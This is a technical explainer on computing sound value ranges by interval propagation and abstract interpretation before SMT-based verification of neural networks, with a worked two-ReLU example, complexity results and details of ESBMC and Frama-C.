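# Inferring reachable value ranges for variables before formal verification of neural networks

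## What is being verified, and why value ranges are computed first

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or of finding an input on which it fails. Testing is rarely enough, because even two 32-bit floating-point inputs between 0 and 1 allow about 2^60 combinations. Verification tools therefore analyze whole sets of inputs at once. One family of tools translates the network and the requirement into a logical formula and runs a solver on it. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so it helps to first run a much faster calculation that finds a value range for each variable in the network, which is an interval [l, u] containing every value the variable can take.

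### Networks and properties

A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The sum itself, u = w1x1 + … + wmxm + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. Three activation functions recur in the literature:

- ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with 0;
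- sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1;
- tanh(u) = 2·sigmoid(2u) − 1, the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification starts after training and treats them as constants.

A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons with zero bias, and an output that adds the two neurons' values:

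f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2)

Let both inputs range over [0, 1], and let the requirement be f ≤ 6.

Requirements of this kind are safety properties, which state that every input in a region H gives an output in a region G. An input in H whose output falls outside G is a counterexample. A property is safe if it has no counterexample and falsifiable otherwise. In the example, H is the unit square and G is the set of numbers up to 6. Robustness is also a safety property, where H contains all inputs close to some reference input and G contains all outputs that give the highest score to the correct class. Sena and colleagues took a 5 × 5 pixel image of the letter "A", let every pixel vary by up to 80 grey levels, and required the network to keep scoring "A" above every other class. The network failed, and their tool produced an altered image as a counterexample.

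### The network as a program

A deployed network is a piece of software, and Sena and colleagues verify it as such. In C, the example and its property look like this:

```c
int main() {
  float x1 = nondet_float();
  float x2 = nondet_float();
  assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 1);
  assume(x2 >= 0 && x2 <= 1);

  float a = 2*x1 - 3*x2;
  float b = x1 + 4*x2;
  float ra = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
  float rb = b < 0 ? 0 : b;
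  float f = ra + rb;

  assert(f <= 6);
}
```

The call `nondet_float()` stands for an arbitrary floating-point number, so the program represents all its possible runs together. The two `assume` lines encode H by discarding every run in which either condition is false, regardless of what would have happened later in that run. The `assert` line encodes G, which the tool has to prove, and any remaining run that fails it is a violation.

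### From program to formula

Bounded model checking turns such a program into a formula. A state of the program consists of the current position in the code and the values of all variables. Menezes, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers*, write the formula for runs of up to k states as

I(s1) ∧ T(s1, s2) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1), sk) ∧ (¬φ(s1) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sk))

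Here I picks out the permitted starting states, T holds between two states when the program can step from one to the next, and φ is the property. The last bracket contains the property *negated*, so the formula is true of exactly those runs that break it. For the example, the formula amounts to the following conditions, all of which must hold together:

- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- a = 2x1 − 3x2 and b = x1 + 4x2
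- ra = (0 if a < 0, otherwise a) and rb = (0 if b < 0, otherwise b)
- f = ra + rb
- f > 6

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then looks for values that satisfy the constraints. It handles logical structure (and, or, not) together with theories of particular objects, such as real numbers, arrays or bit-vectors, which are variables of fixed bit width. If the solver finds such values, those of x1 and x2 are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, the property holds. If the constraint were f > 4 instead of f > 6, the solver could return x1 = x2 = 1, which gives a = −1, b = 5 and f = 5.

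For software in general, the bound k is a weakness because a violation may lie beyond it. A feedforward network always finishes after the same fixed number of steps, so a large enough k covers every run and the answer "no counterexample" is a proof. The annual competition for network verifiers uses the same convention without the C code. Under its rules, a specification describes the counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that the description is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

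### Why the search is hard

The weighted sums cause little trouble, since solvers deal with linear equations and inequalities efficiently. The if-then-else in each ReLU is what hurts. Once somebody fixes which branch each ReLU takes, f becomes an ordinary linear function, but the example has two ReLUs and so four combinations:

| a = 2x1 − 3x2 | b = x1 + 4x2 | f becomes | Largest value on the unit square |
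|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 | 3x1 + x2 | 11/3, at (1, 2/3) |
| a < 0 | b ≥ 0 | x1 + 4x2 | 5, at (1, 1) |
| a ≥ 0 | b < 0 | 2x1 − 3x2 | no such input |
| a < 0 | b < 0 | 0 | no such input |

The maximum is 5, so f ≤ 6 holds. With n ReLUs, the table has up to 2^n rows. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that a solver that enumerates the cases runs into this growth in practice as well as in theory. The paper's test networks, prototypes for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 10^90. The Reluplex algorithm repairs a candidate solution step by step and splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to, which let it ignore many ReLUs in the experiments.

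That helps on many networks but, unless P = NP, cannot help on all of them. Deciding whether a real-valued ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that checking a proposed solution is quick, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017 with a proof that had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original argument for membership in NP guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but didn't limit how many digits the guessed numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which branch each ReLU takes. This leaves a linear program (see the table above), which can be solved in polynomial time.

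Their version also shows that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, however many inputs and weights there are.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights. The construction encodes a logical formula of m clauses as a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied, so finding this maximum determines whether the formula can be satisfied. For the formulas in the proof, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11) to every weight and bias leaves the answer (safe or unsafe) unchanged with probability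 at least 1 − e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. Because the theorem concerns starting networks picked by an adversary, it leaves open whether trained networks are usually hard to verify, and experience with Reluplex suggests that many are not.

### Three arithmetics, three networks

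The table above treats f as a function on real numbers, but the C program computes in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so (p + q) + r can differ from p + (q + r). Small devices often use fixed-point numbers instead, which have a fixed number of fractional bits. In the notation of Sena and colleagues, the format ⟨k, l⟩ has k bits for the sign and the whole part and l bits for the fraction. In ⟨5, 3⟩, 3.25 is 00011|010 (whole part 3, fraction 2/8), and anything finer than 1/8 is lost. Converting a network to such a format is one kind of quantisation. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) notes that the exact verification problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which makes it harder still in the worst case.

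The real, floating-point and fixed-point versions of a network are best thought of as three different functions, and a property can hold for one and fail for another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives a minimal example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating point it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

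A tool's success depends heavily on whether it verifies the network's mathematical model or its code. Manino and colleagues report that the best verifiers for the mathematical model can prove robustness for networks of more than a million neurons. They also ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with neural network code, where the tools had to respect floating-point behaviour. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Anyone who wants a guarantee about the code that runs therefore has a strong reason to make the solver's problem smaller.

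### Ranges first

The idea is to compute a value range for every variable before the solver starts, and to give the solver these ranges along with the formula. In the example, b = x1 + 4x2 is a sum of two terms that cannot be negative, so b cannot be negative. The second ReLU therefore never changes its input, and the solver can treat it as rb = b, which eliminates the lower half of the table before any search. The pre-activation a takes both signs on the unit square, so its ReLU is undecided and the solver still has to consider both branches. The worst-case number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so each ReLU that a range decides can halve it. Ranges also show how many bits an integer variable needs, and which rows of a table of precomputed activation values a neuron can reach.

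All this depends on the ranges being sound. A sound range includes every reachable value, though it may also include values that never occur. For b, the range [−100, 100] is sound but useless; [0, 5] is sound and as tight as possible; [0, 4] is unsound, since b = 5 at (1, 1). A range that is too wide wastes solver time, but one that is too narrow can invalidate the proof. Sena and colleagues pass ranges to the model checker as extra `assume` instructions, which discard every run outside the range without checking whether it could occur. If the only counterexamples are among the discarded runs, the tool will report a falsifiable property as safe. A sound range is an invariant, a statement true at its point in the program in every permitted run, so assuming it removes no runs.

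These techniques are much older than their use in neural network verification. Menezes and colleagues credit interval analysis to Ramon E. Moore, who introduced it in scientific computing to bound rounding errors. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) supplied the general theory, in which an analyser runs a program on simplified descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, instead of on single values.

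In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined intervals with a solver in what was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of a neural network. The network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm from six joint angles. They replaced its sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of adjustable width and had the solver HySAT search for an output beyond the allowed limits. For one property that even the widest boxes could prove, HySAT took 0.13 seconds at width 0.5, 30 seconds at width 0.05 and about 27 hours at width 0.005. They concluded that it was reasonable to start with wide boxes and narrow them only when the solver returned a spurious counterexample.

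The most successful approach for real-valued networks is still to compute bounds that take little compute, then split the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds through the network on a GPU, then splits cases by branch and bound and uses each split to update the bounds.

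## How intervals are propagated through a network

The way to find value ranges that takes the least computation is to run the network once on intervals instead of numbers. The input region gives an interval for each input, each layer computes intervals for its neurons from the intervals it receives, and the last layer gives a range for the output. This method is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP) in papers on neural networks.

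### The rules for one layer

An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Suppose that each input xj lies between lj and uj. A neuron's sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower end and every input with a negative weight at its upper end. It is largest in the opposite case. To compute this for a whole layer at once, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, split W into two matrices. W+ keeps the positive entries and has 0 elsewhere, and W− keeps the negative ones. The bounds on z are then:

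- lower: W+·l + W−·u + b
- upper: W+·u + W−·l + b

The split is necessary because multiplying by a negative weight reverses the order of the endpoints. For −3x with x in [0, 1], the lower endpoint, x = 0, gives the largest value, 0.

The same rule is shorter when written with centres c = (l + u)/2 and radii r = (u − l)/2. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, in which the new centre is W·c + b and the new radius is |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

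Activation functions act on one neuron at a time. If the function σ never decreases, as with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, we only need to apply it to the two endpoints, so the interval [l, u] becomes [σ(l), σ(u)].

The endpoint values may not bound the output of a non-monotone function such as GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises. On [−2, 1] its endpoint values are about −0.05 and 0.84, so a range based on them alone would miss the minimum and be unsound. The correct rule also evaluates the function at every turning point inside the interval, and takes the smallest and largest of all these values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that this takes little computation for any function made of finitely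 many monotone pieces, a class that includes the common activation functions.

### Soundness and cost

Let B0 be the box of allowed inputs and Bk the box that the rules produce after layer k. Soundness means that for every allowed input, the values after layer k lie in Bk, and it follows by induction over the layers.

1. For k = 0 this is true by definition.
2. Suppose it is true for layer k − 1. Take any allowed input, and let v be the values it produces after layer k − 1, so that v lies in B(k−1).
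3. The rule for layer k gives a box that contains the layer's output for *every* point of B(k−1). In particular it contains the output for v, so the claim holds for layer k.

The argument only needs each rule to be sound by itself. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, state the same fact for compositions of functions in general, along with two other useful properties. Shrinking the input box never widens the output range, and a box that consists of a single point gives exactly the network's output at that point. (All this assumes exact arithmetic. An analysis that itself runs in floating point has to allow for its own rounding errors.)

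If the final range satisfies the property, the network does too. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because Bk may contain points that no input produces, and the rule for the next layer propagates them along with the reachable ones.

An ordinary forward pass needs one matrix product per layer. The centre and radius form needs two, one with W and one with |W|, so the analysis takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The version with W+ and W− has four products, but each nonzero entry of W appears in only one of the two matrices, so the number of multiplications by nonzero entries is the same. Faza and colleagues, who use networks as fast substitutes for physical simulations, contrast this with searching numerically for the smallest and largest output, which requires solving two optimisation problems for every output value, each with many forward passes.

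### The example in full

For f = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2) on the unit square, the rules give the following ranges:

| Variable | Smallest and largest value under the rules | Computed range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2x1 − 3x2 | 2·0 − 3·1 and 2·1 − 3·0 | [−3, 2] | [−3, 2] |
| b = x1 + 4x2 | 0 + 4·0 and 1 + 4·1 | [0, 5] | [0, 5] |
| ra = ReLU(a) | ReLU(−3) and ReLU(2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
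| rb = ReLU(b) | ReLU(0) and ReLU(5) | [0, 5] | [0, 5] |
| f = ra + rb | 0 + 0 and 2 + 5 | [0, 7] | [0, 5] |

As before, only the first ReLU remains undecided. The output range [0, 7] is enough to prove f ≤ 7 but not f ≤ 6. The second bound also holds, since f never exceeds 5, but a solver has to prove it.

The first four ranges are exact, so only the final addition introduces error. The sum could reach 7 only if ra = 2 and rb = 5 on the same input, but ra = 2 requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where rb is only 1.

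### The lost dependency between neurons

A box records one range per variable but not which combinations of values can occur. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give the simplest case, x − x for x in [0, 1]. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], as if the two occurrences of x could have different values.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) breaks a network into elementary steps, which shows where this happens. One step copies a value, turning x into the pair (x, x). The pairs that can occur form the diagonal of a square, but the interval rule returns the whole square. The extra pairs do no harm until a later sum combines the copies. In the example, both neurons use copies of x1 and x2, and the output adds the two neurons together.

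The same reasoning explains why the ranges of a and b are exact. Each input occurs only once in a weighted sum, and the inputs in a box vary independently, so the combination of endpoints that gives the extreme value is itself an allowed input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) rely on this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, where their verifier never uses a more computationally intensive method for the first layer's pre-activations.

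Even when the interval for each neuron is exact, the box formed by combining the intervals can contain unreachable points. The unit square maps to a parallelogram of pairs (a, b) with corners (0, 0), (2, 1), (−1, 5) and (−3, 4). The parallelogram has area 11, while the box [−3, 2] × [0, 5] has area 25, so more than half of the box is unreachable.

If the input region is not a box, intervals already lose precision at the input. Le and colleagues verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals, where an error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all symbols by the same unknown angle. Giving each coordinate its own interval ignores that the symbols share this angle, so they instead add the rotation to the network as an extra linear layer with two inputs. For their largest network, this reduced the median bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27, even though they were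 already using linear bounds, which are tighter than plain intervals.

### Depth and the size of the input region

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse how the error accumulates in networks without activation functions, where everything can be written down exactly. If the layers have weight matrices W1, …, WL and every input varies by ε in both directions, then the radii of the outputs are

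- exactly: |WL ⋯ W1| · ε (with ε for every input)
- by intervals: |WL| ⋯ |W1| · ε

The exact and interval formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel, while the interval formula takes absolute values at each layer, before they can cancel. Without its ReLUs, the running example would compute a + b = 3x1 + x2, which has a true range of [0, 4], but intervals give [−3, 7]. The input x2 reaches the output with weights −3 and 4, which add up to 1, but the interval calculation adds their absolute values and gets 7.

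Mao and colleagues define *tightness* as the exact radius divided by the interval radius, which here gives 2/5. For randomly initialised weights, they show that tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. It stays at 1 if, for each input and output, all paths between them contribute with the same sign, as they do when all weights are non-negative. This condition is a severe restriction, leaving only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free in a two-layer network whose overall matrix has d × d non-zero entries.

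Training can change this, however. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained to have good interval bounds reach a tightness close to 1 but lose some accuracy, whereas other training methods barely improve tightness. So the usefulness of plain intervals depends a lot on how the network was trained, and I expect them to be of little use in the later layers of a deep network with ordinary training.

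 Le and colleagues likewise note that interval bounds often become vacuous on deep networks.

The size of the input region matters in two ways. In a purely linear network all widths grow in proportion to the region, so the absolute error grows while the tightness stays the same. With ReLUs, a larger region also leaves more of them undecided. Squares of increasing size around the point (0.5, 0.5) show this in the running example:

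| Each input in | Range of a | Interval range of f | True range of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [−1, 0] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [0.3, 0.7] | [−1.5, 0.5] | [1.5, 4] | [1.5, 3.5] |
| [0.1, 0.9] | [−2.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 6] | [0.5, 4.5] |
| [0, 1] | [−3, 2] | [0, 7] | [0, 5] |

On the smallest square, the first ReLU always outputs 0, so interval propagation cannot combine incompatible values of the two ReLUs, and the interval range is exact. Once a can be positive, the upper bound rises twice as fast as the true maximum. Intervals alone are still enough to prove f ≤ 6 when both inputs lie in [0.1, 0.9], but not on the whole unit square.

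Even a small region can give a loose range, though. Near (0.8, 0.2), both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so f equals 3x1 + x2. The interval range is 2.5 times as wide as the true range, however small the square is.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layer to each element of a sequence in turn, so a long input makes it behave like a very deep network. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied when intervals remain informative in this setting. Their networks keep a state h and update it at each step to T·h + u, where u depends on the current input.

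In some recurrent models, including the state-space model Mamba, each component of the state has its own multiplier between 0 and 1 and does not mix with the others. Because the multipliers are non-negative, there are no opposite signs to cancel, so repeating the step adds no looseness beyond what is already in the ranges for the multipliers and the input term u. For example, with a fixed multiplier of 0.9 and u in [−ε, ε], the radius of the state is at most ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε for any sequence length.

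Interval bounds can grow exponentially when a layer rotates its state, even if the true state stays bounded. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of the origin. But enclosing a rotated box in one with sides parallel to the axes requires a larger box, and here that enlargement outweighs the shrinkage. The interval radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 13ε after 10 steps and more than 22,000ε after 50. Disks avoid this enlargement because a rotated disk is still a disk. For the corresponding layers with fixed complex multipliers, disks overestimate the radius of the reachable set by a factor of at most π/2, regardless of the number of steps.

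Interval propagation can fail even more abruptly on networks with gates. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units, a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps in memory. Its reachable states span a distance proportional to ε, but the interval box approaches a width of at least 0.943 for every ε above zero. A smaller ε delays this, but the delay grows only with log(1/ε). In the gated models they trained, the boxes saturated after a few dozen tokens.

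### What intervals can express

The looseness of a range depends on how a network computes its function, and not just on the function. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], interval analysis gives [−1, 2] for the sum and the exact range [0, 1] for the nested version, whose outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values. This raises the question of whether every function has a network for which interval analysis is precise.

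Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function f on a bounded closed region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval range on every box in the region has endpoints within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. Their proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a network for each slice out of flat-topped bumps. Clipping keeps each slice's interval range within the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute any error.

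Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and many other activation functions. They also showed that no efficient method can construct such networks in general. Such a network would reveal the approximate range of the function at the cost of two forward passes. But for a given network with outputs between 0 and 1, approximating the range to within any tolerance below 1/2 is harder than NP-complete problems, under a standard complexity assumption. (With a tolerance of 1/2 one can always answer 1/2.)

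The error δ cannot be eliminated even for some very simple tasks. For example, a network that should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2 could compute 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. For inputs within r of 0, its true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r < 1. Interval propagation allows both ReLUs to reach their maximum at once, so it gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r and proves the sign only for r < 1/2. Other networks allow proofs for radii closer to 1, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network allows an interval proof of the correct sign for every radius below 1 around all three points.

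The main lemma is that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, interval analysis includes that value in the range it computes for some interval strictly between them. A network with the correct signs must cross zero at −1 and at 1, so the computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) contains 0, even though the network is positive there.

The limits are stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval analysis cannot prove for any such network that every point is classified robustly within radius α. This threshold is 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Some one-hidden-layer networks do classify all these points robustly, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

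*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that interval analysis can be exact for some functions, including every piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls. With two variables, it is not exact even for max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square the true maximum is 1, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2, and the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately still gives 3/2. No finite ReLU network that computes max makes the latter method exact on every box. Like the running example, the formula for max above adds terms that depend on the same inputs.

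These impossibility results assume real numbers. For floating-point networks, Hwang and colleagues proved that any target function has a network whose interval range on every box within [−1, 1]^d runs exactly from the smallest to the largest value of the rounded function on that box. The zero-crossing argument no longer applies, because a floating-point function can jump from a negative to a positive value between neighbouring inputs. The theorem even covers networks whose activation function is the identity, since rounding errors alone make them nonlinear.

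Provably robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, Hwang and colleagues cite accuracies above 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for the best provably robust ones. The existence theorems suggest that this gap arises because suitable networks are hard to find or too large, not because none exist. The theorems help less with verification, because a verifier has to work with the network it is given, and the hardness result of Wang and colleagues rules out an efficient general way to replace that network with one that intervals analyse precisely.

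## How code analysers find value ranges in a network's source code

The layer rules in the last section apply to a network described by weight matrices and activation functions. A verifier for C code has to work from assignments, branches, loops, arrays and function calls instead. General-purpose analysers handle all of these by abstract interpretation. They run the program on intervals and keep, for each point in the code, one interval per variable that contains every value the variable can take there.

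### Ranges at every statement

ESBMC is the model checker that Sena and colleagues used on their networks. It compiles a C program into GOTO, a small intermediate language in which if-statements and loops become conditional jumps, and computes ranges on the result. In their 2024 case study, Menezes and colleagues build this analysis from four operations:

- Initialisation gives every variable its full range, (−∞, +∞).
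- A transformation updates the ranges at each statement. For an assignment it evaluates the right-hand side on intervals. For a condition such as x ≤ 10 it intersects the range of x with (−∞, 10].
- A join merges the ranges where two paths meet, by taking the smallest interval that contains both.
- Widening speeds up the analysis of loops by enlarging ranges that keep growing.

The analysis works through a list of statements, starting with the first one in the program. Whenever the ranges at a statement change, that statement goes back on the list. The analysis stops when the list is empty. Another pass would then change nothing, and every range is an invariant at its statement.

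Joins can add values that never occur. One program in the case study sets a variable to either 4 or 6, and the join gives [4, 6], which also contains 5. The range is still narrow enough to prove the assertion that the variable plus 2 is at least 6, so ESBMC replaces the assertion's condition with the constant "true" before the solver starts.

The same operations reproduce the ReLU rule, although none is specific to ReLU. Suppose the first ReLU in the running example is an if-statement, and a has the range [−3, 2] just before it. On the path where a < 0, the range narrows to the negative values and the program sets ra to 0. On the other path, a lies in [0, 2] and ra equals a. The join of [0, 0] and [0, 2] is [0, 2], as before. For the second neuron, b lies in [0, 5], so intersecting its range with b < 0 gives an empty interval. No execution can take that path, so ESBMC replaces its statements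 with empty ones.

These ranges also hold for the floating-point program, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers and all the endpoints are whole numbers that a float can store exactly. The program's `assume` lines also rule out NaN, the special value for undefined results, because every ordered comparison with NaN is false.

Storing one interval per variable at every statement requires M × N intervals for M statements and N variables, and in unrolled network code both M and N grow with the network. To save memory, ESBMC shares each interval between statements until that interval changes, and stores nothing for variables that still have their full range.

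### Contractors

Intersecting ranges is easy when a condition compares one variable with a constant. If the condition involves several variables, an analyser can use a contractor, a function that shrinks a box of ranges without removing any point that satisfies the condition. *ESBMC v7.4* (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, 2023) describes how ESBMC applies a contractor to the conditions of if-statements and loops. This forward-backward contractor first evaluates the condition on intervals, then works backwards from the result to narrow the variables' ranges.

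Take the condition 2x1 − 3x2 ≥ 0 with both inputs in [0, 1]:

1. Going forward, the left-hand side has the range [−3, 2], and the condition cuts this to [0, 2].
2. Going backward, 3x2 equals 2x1 minus the left-hand side, so it lies in [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. Hence x2 is at most 2/3. The same step for x1 gives nothing new.

This is enough to prove f ≤ 6, which plain intervals could not do on the whole unit square. When the condition holds, b = x1 + 4x2 is at most 1 + 8/3 = 11/3, so f is at most 2 + 11/3, or about 5.67. When it fails, the first ReLU outputs 0 and f is at most 5.

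Whether an analyser finds this bound depends on the layout of the code. The C program in the first section stores 2x1 − 3x2 in a variable a and computes b before testing a < 0. A contractor for that test narrows a but not x2. An analyser would find the better bound only if the code tested the inputs directly and computed b and f separately on each branch, or if the analyser itself did the equivalent.

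### A loop that sums eight products

C code for a network often computes a weighted sum in a loop. Sena and colleagues give this function for a neuron with eight inputs:

```c
float potential_8(float *w, float *x, float b) {
  float result = 0;
  for (unsigned int i=0; i<8; ++i) {
    result += w[i] * x[i];
  }
  result += b;
  return result;
}
```

Suppose the weights are 2, −3, 1, 4, −1, 2, −2 and 1, the bias is 0, and every input lies in [0, 1]. An analyser that used only joins to follow the loop could find a larger range on each pass. It would take far too long on a loop with millions of iterations, and it might never stop on an endless one.

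Widening avoids this by extrapolating. If the upper bound of a range has grown since the last visit, ESBMC's rule for plain integer intervals replaces it with +∞, and if the lower bound has fallen, the rule replaces it with −∞. Each bound can jump only once, so the analysis soon settles. The same rule, applied to this loop, gives:

| Arrival at the top of the loop | i | result |
|---|---|---|
| First | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
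| Second, after the join | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Second, after widening | [0, +∞) | [0, +∞) |
| Third, after the join | [0, +∞) | [−3, +∞) |
| Third, after widening | [0, +∞) | (−∞, +∞) |

On the fourth arrival, nothing changes and the analysis stops. The condition i < 8 cuts the range of i back to [0, 7] inside the loop, so the array accesses are within bounds. But no condition involves `result`, so it stays unbounded, as do the weighted sums that later layers compute from it.

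Unrolling the loop fixes this by making eight copies of its body, each with a single known value of i. Each product then uses its own weight, and the final range is [−6, 10]. This range is exact in real arithmetic because each input occurs only once. An analyser that unrolled the loop but kept a single range, [−3, 4], for the whole weight array would get [−24, 32].

Sena and colleagues consider interval analysis sufficient because, they write, neural network code contains no loops. Their own function contains one, but their argument still holds if the analyser unrolls it. The number of iterations is constant, so the unrolled code does exactly what the loop does. They also tested a version without the loop, which adds the products in pairs. The two versions produced the same outcome on 155 of 156 verification problems, and the exception was a timeout.

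Unrolling too few loop iterations only makes the range analysis less precise, because joins and widening cover the remaining iterations. In the bounded model checking stage, however, the formula leaves those iterations out, so the solver would miss a violation in them. To catch this, model checkers add an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop finishes within the unrolled iterations.

### Integers that wrap around

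The intervals so far treat integers as unbounded, but machine integers have a fixed size, and arithmetic on them can wrap around. For example, a signed 4-bit integer holds values from −8 to 7. If x lies in [5, 7], unbounded arithmetic puts x + 2 in [7, 9], but with wraparound the possible results are 7, −8 and −7. The range [7, 9] is therefore unsound, and the smallest ordinary interval containing all three results is [−8, 7], which covers every value the integer can hold.

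Wrapped intervals arrange the machine's integers in a ring and describe a range as an arc. If l ≤ u, the pair ⟨l, u⟩ means l ≤ x ≤ u. Otherwise, it means x ≥ l or x ≤ u. In the example, ⟨7, −7⟩ contains exactly the three possible results.

Wrapped intervals are more precise, but joining them takes more work. There are two ways round the ring from one arc to another, so two arcs don't always have a unique smallest arc that contains both. In the experiments of Menezes and colleagues, ESBMC solved fewer programs with wrapped intervals than with plain ones, and verification times doubled for programs generated from hardware descriptions. However, the test programs contained no undefined overflows, so there was much less reason to use wrapped intervals. There is more reason to use them for a fixed-point network whose sums can overflow.

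### Floating-point ranges in Frama-C

Sena and colleagues also took ranges for their networks from Frama-C, an open-source framework for analysing C programs, and its plug-in Eva (Evolved Value Analysis). Eva handles floating-point variables as well as integers. Frama-C's *Module Float_interval.Make* builds intervals with floating-point endpoints at different precisions, and supports NaN and infinite values.

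The command for the network experiments was `frama-c -eva -eva-plevel 255 -eva-precision 11`. Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), in *The Eva plug-in*, the manual for the release of July 2026, explain both options:

- `-eva-precision` controls several parameters that trade precision against speed.
- `-eva-plevel` matters when a program writes to an array and the index is uncertain. If the write could affect more cells than the limit, Eva approximates instead of updating each cell. The default is 200, and the manual advises considering the option for large arrays and matrices.

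For network code, loop unrolling probably matters most. With `-eva-auto-loop-unroll`, Eva fully unrolls simple loops with fewer iterations than a set limit. The limits suggested in the manual go up to a few hundred, which is enough for a neuron with eight inputs, but a layer with thousands of inputs needs a higher limit or an annotation on the loop.

Eva has other tools for loops that are too long to unroll. Users can supply widening hints, which are values at which a growing bound should stop before it jumps to infinity. Hints would not help with `result`, because if its upper bound stopped at 10, the next pass could add as much as 4 and push it past the hint. A gauge, which relates a variable to the number of completed iterations, suits this loop better. Each pass adds between −3 and 4, so after eight passes the sum lies in [−24, 32]. But Eva's gauges work only for integers and pointers,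 so at best they would help with fixed-point networks.

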